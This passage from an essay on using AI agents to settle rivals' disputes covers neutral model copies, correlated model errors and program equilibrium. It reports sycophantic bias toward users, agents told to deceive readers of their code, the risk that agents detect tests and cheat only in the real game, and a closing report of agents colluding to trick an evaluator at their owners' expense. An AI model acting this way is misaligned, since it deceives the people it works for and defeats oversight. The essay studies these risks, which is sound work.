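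Qwen2.5-7B favoured the user's side in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 did so on average but went against the user in some. Labelling an account "my side" typically multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of choosing it by about 11,000, so odds of 1 to 100 when the account belonged to the other party would become 110 to 1 when it belonged to the user.

Asking the models to ignore which party was the user reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Asking GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favour the other party. Christian and Mazor then gave the models the verdict of a fresh copy that couldn't favour the user, because it had seen the same accounts under neutral labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 adopted 83% of the verdicts that favoured the user and 76% of those that didn't.

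Rivals should therefore use the neutral copy's estimate without letting each agent decide whether to accept it. They should also write the copy's instructions themselves. When Christian and Mazor let the models decide whether to consult a copy, the models rarely did so in these disputes, and when they did, they often gave it too little information.

Hanson's argument about the origin of priors gives a claimant a reason to trust the neutral copy over its own more hopeful agent. Hanson had to ask people to imagine having received the other side's prior, but anyone can run a model again with the roles reversed. Suppose a copy that has read both files gives A a 0.75 chance of winning when it represents A, and gives B a 0.75 chance when it represents B. The extra confidence depends only on which side the copy was assigned, which has nothing to do with who would win a war. Averaging the two answers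 puts A's chance at 0.5, and the neutral copy should give a similar figure.

The evidence for this remedy is still thin. Christian and Mazor tested two older models on disputes about who was right, and measured fairness but not accuracy. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) lists other biases in models acting as judges. The models respond to the order of the answers, their length and style, appeals to authority, and any conclusion the question hints at. Each claimant would therefore have a reason to write a long file with many expert opinions. The rivals could limit this by agreeing on a fixed format and averaging the copy's estimates over both orders of presentation.

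Rivals would find it harder to choose a neutral model if their agents came from different developers. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models preferred job candidates and technologies aligned with themselves over those aligned with other models, and that instructions to be neutral did little to reduce this preference. If both rivals use the same model, the preference shouldn't favour either of them.

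A neutral copy also has to read both sides' secrets, so the rivals would still need the protected hardware or trusted third party described earlier, and a way to check that the files are true.

### When every model makes the same mistake

Even an unbiased copy can be wrong, and asking more copies won't reveal the error. Chang and Chang (2026) point out in *TRACE* that when one model's answers agree, the agreement may come from the model rather than the facts.

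*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small language models on Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of an unfamiliar quantity. Each model's repeated answers scattered independently around its own average. Averaging them removed the scatter but not the error in the average, which other models tended to share. Across 105 pairs of models, the correlation between their average errors was 0.83, or between 0.60 and 0.69 after allowing for a few extreme questions and for the size of the answers. In one other setting it was about 0.4.

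Suppose the errors of n models on a panel have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ between them. The variance of their average error is the variance of one model's error times (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For independent models, the factor would be 1/n, so the panel's average error has the same variance as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent models.

| Average correlation ρ | 3 models | 5 models | 15 models | Limit for any number |
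|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 15 | None |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.83 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If one model's estimate of p is typically off by 0.15, the average estimate from five models with independent errors would typically be off by about 0.07. If their errors had a correlation of 0.6, the average would typically be off by about 0.12.

Taking a vote doesn't correct the errors that models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

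It is unclear how much rivals would gain by choosing models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more correlated when the models shared a developer or base architecture, and when they were more accurate. But the Fermi study found no clear difference between models of the same family and models of different families.

Shared errors needn't prevent a settlement, and can even make one easier, because the rivals accept or reject a lottery based on their estimates, not the truth. Suppose A and B each rely on a different model, both models are typically off by 0.15, and the errors follow a bell curve. If the errors are independent, the optimism gap exceeds 0.3 about 8% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the gap exceeds 0.3 only about 1% of the time. If A and B share a single estimator, the gap is always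 zero.

A shared error may hurt only one side. Suppose A's real chance of winning is 0.75, but both sides use a model that estimates it at 0.4. With war costs of 0.15 each, they accept any lottery that gives A a chance between 0.25 and 0.55, and might settle on 0.4, though war would have been worth 0.60 to A. If A finds a second model that gives the correct figure, it will demand at least 0.60, while B, still relying on the first model, will allow at most 0.55. They then cannot agree on a lottery unless B accepts the new estimate too.

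B has reason to doubt the second model, because A would look for another model even if the first one were right and A disliked its answer. A could consult ten models privately and show B only the most favourable result. The rivals can avoid this by choosing the models, the wording of the question and the rule for combining the answers before anyone sees an estimate. Neither side then knows which side the errors will favour, so both can accept the procedure.

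## AI agents that can inspect each other

Rivals cannot read a prince's mind, but one AI agent could in principle examine the files and machines that make up another. If B can read the program that decides whether A will fight, B may not have to rely on A's word. How much this helps depends on which parts of A are visible to B.

### What there is to inspect

An AI agent's *source code* is the ordinary program around the model. It controls when the model runs and can contain fixed rules, such as a rule to accept the result of a draw. The *weights* determine how the model answers. The agent's *memory and logs* hold its instructions, evidence and past reasoning. Its *hardware and resources* include the computers it runs on and any money, machines or troops it controls.

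Each of these bears on a different obstacle to agreed odds:

| What B inspects | What this can remove | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A's source code | False promises about any rule written into the code | The model's judgement wherever the code defers to it, and A's strength |
| A's weights | Some doubt about how A reasons, because B can run a copy and test it | Its behaviour in cases B doesn't test, A's evidence, and A's strength |
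| A's memory and logs | False reports about the evidence A has recorded | Anything A never recorded, and whether the records are true |
| A's hardware and resources | False claims about strength that B can count | How well A would use it, and whatever A has hidden |

Weights and memory are more useful together, because B can then run a copy of A's agent on A's own files and ask it for p_A. B gets the estimate that A's agent would give to its own side, which the methods for exchanging honest estimates need.

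Inspection can leave A worse off, though, because B could learn the lowest odds A would accept and offer exactly those. A therefore has reason to ask for a binding promise before letting B inspect it.

### Programs that read each other's code

Moshe Tennenholtz introduced *program equilibrium* in 2004. Each player submits a program, which receives the other player's program as input and then chooses an action. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

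Suppose two rivals have agreed on a fair draw, but either could attack while the other waits for it. A surprise attack wins 90% of the time, and war lowers each side's payoff by 0.15. Attacking a waiting rival is worth 0.75, waiting for the draw together is worth 0.50, fighting after both attack is worth 0.35, and waiting while the rival attacks is worth −0.05. Whatever the other does, each side does better by attacking. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both attack.

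Suppose each side can submit a program that waits for the draw if the other side's program is identical and attacks otherwise. If both sides submit it, both wait and each gets 0.50. If only one side does, its program attacks, and the other side gets at most 0.35. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) calls such programs CliqueBots.

A CliqueBot attacks any program that differs from it by even a single character, including one that would behave in exactly the same way. DupocBot, whose name stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation", cooperates if it can prove within a fixed length that its opponent will cooperate with it. Andrew Critch and his colleagues showed in 2022 that two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though neither can cooperate until it has proved that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result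 in logic which implies that if a system can prove "if my cooperation is provable, then I cooperate", it can also prove that it cooperates.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) writes out this theory in Lean 4, a language in which software verifies every step of a proof. The programs it covers are only a few lines long, but Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that, for programs in general, Rice's theorem rules out any method that can always determine how a program will behave. A program that attacks unless it can prove its opponent is peaceful will therefore attack some peaceful opponents.

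Duclaux and colleagues also study rivals who see only part of each other's programs. In their model, a program receives a set of probabilities over what its opponent might be. If these single out one program, the model is the same as full transparency, and if they reveal nothing, it is the same as the ordinary game. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the amount that emerged when more successful programs became more common over time. Partial inspection may therefore help, at least between simple programs.

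None of this addresses private information about strength. A CliqueBot can commit a side to a lottery at odds of 0.5, but a strong side that expects to face a weak one would not submit that program.

### Disclosure on condition

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) combines binding programs with private information. Its example adapts Slantchev and Tarar's take-it-or-leave-it offer. With the earlier numbers (B wins with probability 0.75 if strong and 0.25 if weak, and war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1), if A thinks the two types are equally likely, it offers B a 15% chance in the draw, and a strong B fights.

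DiGiovanni and Clifton add a weak point in B's defences, which is equally likely to be in either of two places. A can make a sneak attack on one of them, whether or not there is a war. They use variables for the gains and losses, so suppose that if A picks the right place, A gains 0.1 and B loses 0.3, and if A picks the wrong one, A loses 0.2. Guessing would lose A 0.05 on average, so A doesn't attack. But inspectors who come to measure B's strength will also see where the weak point is.

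If B allows inspection without conditions, A learns B's type and offers the lowest odds that type will accept. A then attacks the weak point too. B is better off refusing, and refusal leads to war half the time.

B could instead agree to an inspection only if A's program is already bound to hold a particular draw and to leave the weak point alone. Suppose the agreed odds for A are 0.3 if B is strong and 0.8 if B is weak:

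| | B refuses inspection | B accepts it without conditions | B accepts it on condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result if B is strong | War | Draw, A's odds 0.35, then sneak attack | Draw, A's odds 0.30 |
| Result if B is weak | Draw, A's odds 0.85 | Draw, A's odds 0.85, then sneak attack | Draw, A's odds 0.80 |
| Worth to a strong B | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Worth to a weak B | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.20 |
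| Worth to A on average | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

Conditional disclosure is better than refusal for A and for both types of B. A would prefer an unconditional inspection, but B would never agree to one.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's general scheme works as follows:

1. Each side learns its own type and submits a *commitment device*, a rule that takes the other side's device as input.
2. The device reveals its side's type if the other device is the one the agreement calls for. Otherwise it reveals nothing.
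3. If both devices match the agreement, they carry out the agreed action for the types they have revealed. They can base this on a shared random signal, which is how they would hold a lottery.
4. If one side has submitted a different device, the other side's device punishes it.

They prove that this arrangement can support any outcome that is possible and gives every type of each side at least what that type would expect if the other side punished it. They also prove that no other outcome can be an equilibrium of these devices.

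The punishing device has to keep its own side's type secret, because a deviator who learned that type could get a higher payoff. In the earlier example of strong and weak armies, a strong side expects 0.53 from war if it doesn't know its rival's type, and 0.65 if it knows its rival is weak.

In that example, the best mediator still left a 10% chance of war. With devices that reveal true types, the rivals can always draw lots at odds equal to p. A strong side then expects 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68 and a weak side 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.38. Both would expect less from war, 0.53 and 0.23 respectively, so they never fight.

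The result relies on the strong assumptions that the rivals share a prior, can read each other's devices, cannot escape them, and can prove their types. Earlier work lacked this combination. Adam Kalai and his colleagues studied devices that respond to each other, but for players who had no secrets. Françoise Forges added secrets in 2013 but gave the players no way to prove them, so the agreed outcome still had to give them a reason to be honest. Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes let devices reveal types, but only unconditionally, so a player had already revealed its type by the time it needed to punish a rival.

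### Checking behaviour instead of text

The devices in the theorem, like CliqueBots, cooperate only with the exact devices the agreement names. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore describe a program that checks its opponent's behavior instead of its code. It builds on a program by Caspar Oesterheld, which cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does. If two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on. Eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates outright, and each program above it copies that cooperation.

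In DiGiovanni and Clifton's version, cooperating means revealing one's type and carrying out the agreed action. Because the program sometimes cooperates outright, a cheat can exploit it slightly. If the most either side can win is 1, the cheat gains at most 1/(1 − ε)² − 1, which is about 0.02 when ε is 0.01 and 0.23 when ε is 0.1.

Keeping that figure low makes the check longer. The chain is sure to stop only when two levels in a row draw the small probability. With ε at 0.01, that takes about 10,000 levels on average. This might be feasible for a short program but hardly for a large language model.

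The simulated program also must not be able to detect how deep in the chain it is. If it could, it could cooperate in every simulation and cheat in the real game. DiGiovanni and Clifton can keep this information out of a short program, but an AI agent might detect other signs that it is being tested.

### Devices that demand different odds

The theorem doesn't determine which of the many outcomes it allows will occur. If B is strong in the last example, any odds for A from 0.15 to 0.35 are better for both sides than war. But A might submit a device that accepts only odds of at least 0.33 for A, and B one that accepts at most 0.17. The two sides would then fight, even though each device can read the other perfectly.

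Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, argue that a main reason even very capable AI systems might go to war is that each side has to commit while unsure what the other will commit to. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would match people across most kinds of thinking.) Better inspection doesn't remove that uncertainty if both commit at once. They suggest that agents could commit in layers, so that if their demands clash they move to another way of bargaining and fight only if every layer fails.

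Some later work by the same institute, the Center on Long-Term Risk, looks for fallbacks that no side could regret, which it calls safe Pareto improvements. According to *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a 2024 paper by DiGiovanni and others gives conditions under which agents would choose a fallback that leaves each agent no worse off than if that agent had fully conceded. In the example, A would get odds of at least 0.17 and B would let A have at most 0.33, so they could hold a draw at any odds between the two. The result rests on assumptions that the agenda's researchers would like to relax or understand better.

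Clifton and colleagues discuss a lottery much like the ones here. A side reveals its strength and a secret technology, the rival promises not to use what it learns, and they draw lots at odds equal to the chance of winning a war. They argue that agents who can disclose and commit in this way always have an efficient equilibrium open to them, so only practical obstacles would stop them from disclosing. Three such obstacles seem serious to them:

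- An agent that stops to build a more transparent successor may fall behind its rivals.
- AI systems may be able to start destructive conflicts before they are able to inspect each other.
- Some facts about an opponent's willingness to fight may be too complex to reveal except by running expensive simulations of it.

They also warn that small improvements could do harm, because agents whose commitments become somewhat more believable may make threats more often and then carry them out.

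### Whether one agent can read another

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it, but they can't simply read its beliefs from them. Lin and colleagues describe weights as high-dimensional, unstructured and not unique, since different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. They consider it impractical for one network to understand another by taking its weights as input. As of late 2025, researchers who wanted agents to respond to each other's strategies were avoiding weights. Lin and colleagues have each agent write its strategy as ordinary code, which a language model then reads.

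Language models read such code fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. They then hid the programs' class names and removed the comments, and in another version scrambled nearly every name.

| Model | Original code | Class names hidden | Nearly all names scrambled |
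|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o mini, reasoning step by step | 80.1% | 78.4% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, answering at once | 49.4% | 46.5% | 46.5% |

The small drop from scrambling suggests that the better models follow the logic of the code and don't just recognise names like "Tit for Tat". The models did worse on programs that make random choices, which is another reason to leave the draw to a separate device, so that each program only has to accept the result.

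The weak-point example shows how reliably B would need to read A's program. If A keeps the agreement, B gains 0.05 by disclosing. If A's program breaks it after the inspection, B loses 0.30. Disclosure is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of betrayal is below 0.05/0.35, or one in seven. If A offered better terms, with its odds set at 0.25 and 0.75, B would accept a risk of up to one in four, but A would then expect 0.50, no more than it gets without an agreement.

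The best model's error rate of 12%, which looks just good enough, is not the relevant figure because it includes peaceful programs that the model mistook for hostile ones. The test programs also came from a public library and weren't written to mislead an inspector, whereas rivals would have a strong reason to write misleading ones.

### Agents that write programs for each other to read

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents play each other with visible code. Copies of the model Kimi K2 each wrote a program, and the programs played ten rounds. Each agent could then read its opponent's last program and write a new one, ten times in all. While playing, each program could also read its opponent's current code. The researchers ran every pairing ten times in each of two games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players collect coins on a grid, and a player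 who takes a coin of the opponent's colour makes the opponent lose two points.

Some agents had instructions to maximise their score, some to do so as cooperatively as possible, and others to deceive when it helped them and to hide the deception from readers of the code. Almost all the programs designed to mislead came from the deceptive agents, but these agents did not do much better than their opponents. They and the plain score-maximisers moderately exploited the cooperative agents.

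Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated what would happen if the more successful kinds of agent became more common. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over whatever the starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of only cooperative agents was stable, but so was one of only deceptive agents, which means that visible code allowed cooperation but did not guarantee it.

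It is also unclear how much of the cooperation came from reading code. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards, as the agents learned to respond to the history of play. Only 9.9% of the later strategies showed no link to the opponent's previous program. Players who meet ten times can reward and punish each other for past behavior, but claimants to a throne may meet only once. The setting was also favorable because the researchers ensured that each agent played the code it showed.

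Lin and colleagues' agents take turns rewriting their code in response to each other's. A language model proposes each change, using the score and software test results. The method solved several simple coordination games and a task in which agents gather food together on a grid. Both sides gain by agreeing in such games, so the results provide little evidence about rivals for a single prize.

Agents can also bind themselves without showing any code. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which each agent proposes an action, sees the other's proposal, and decides whether to commit. If all commit, the system holds them to their proposals; otherwise, each acts freely. Zhu and colleagues prove that this makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the best equilibrium for both players. In the experiments,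 agents that learned by trial and error earned more under this scheme than under several alternatives. Zhu and colleagues argue that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical.

Two claimants could use the scheme to commit to a lottery at stated odds q, which would stop either from attacking while the other waits. But the scheme would not reveal how strong each side is, so a strong side might still refuse the odds that a weak one proposes.

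### Whether the program shown is the one that fights

DiGiovanni and Clifton note that an agent must convince its rival that the code it has shared really governs its behaviour. A might show B a peaceful program but run a different one. Standard tools solve part of this problem. A *hash* is a short number calculated from a file, and in practice nobody can alter the file without changing the hash. B can therefore compare hashes to check that the program on A's computer matches the one it read. Trusted hardware can also sign a statement of which program it has loaded.

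These checks apply to one machine at one moment. A could update its agent the next day, or keep a second copy elsewhere that made no promises. B would need to know where all of A's machines were and watch them until the draw was over and the prize had changed hands.

Showing the code may also reveal the secrets that the device is supposed to guard. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the private information in separate modules, or letting copies of the agents examine each other inside a sealed box that releases only what their devices permit. The sealed box resembles the protected hardware described earlier and shares its weaknesses. They also expect trouble if developers don't coordinate, because an agent may be unable to confirm a commitment buried in the weights of another company's neural network.

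Formal proof might one day settle such doubts for programs written as code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not try it, and they leave open whether code written by language models can meet machine-checkable safety standards. Neither such checks nor the proofs in Lean would cover decisions that a program leaves to a neural network.

Even if B could read all of A's software, it would not see A's army. The files might describe the army, but, as with the sealed calculations described earlier, B can't tell from them whether the description is true. The theorem assumes that each side can prove its type. If strength lies outside the code, the devices can make the promises binding while the claims about strength remain in doubt, and the 10% chance of war returns. The theorem would apply more fully to rivals whose strength is computing power, since B could measure some of that directly.

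The agents may not control the armies either. A prince whose agent lost the draw could ignore the result and order an attack. Clifton and colleagues, like Powell, see the loser's freedom to fight on as an obstacle to such lotteries. Mutual inspection would remove that obstacle only if the inspected programs controlled the decision to fight, and few rulers would give up that control.

If they did, the princes would face another risk, because agents that can make binding promises to each other can also collude at their owners' expense. Duclaux and colleagues worry about this. They cite reports on the 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which describe OpenAI agents working together to trick an evaluator, with some ending their own runs to get information for others.
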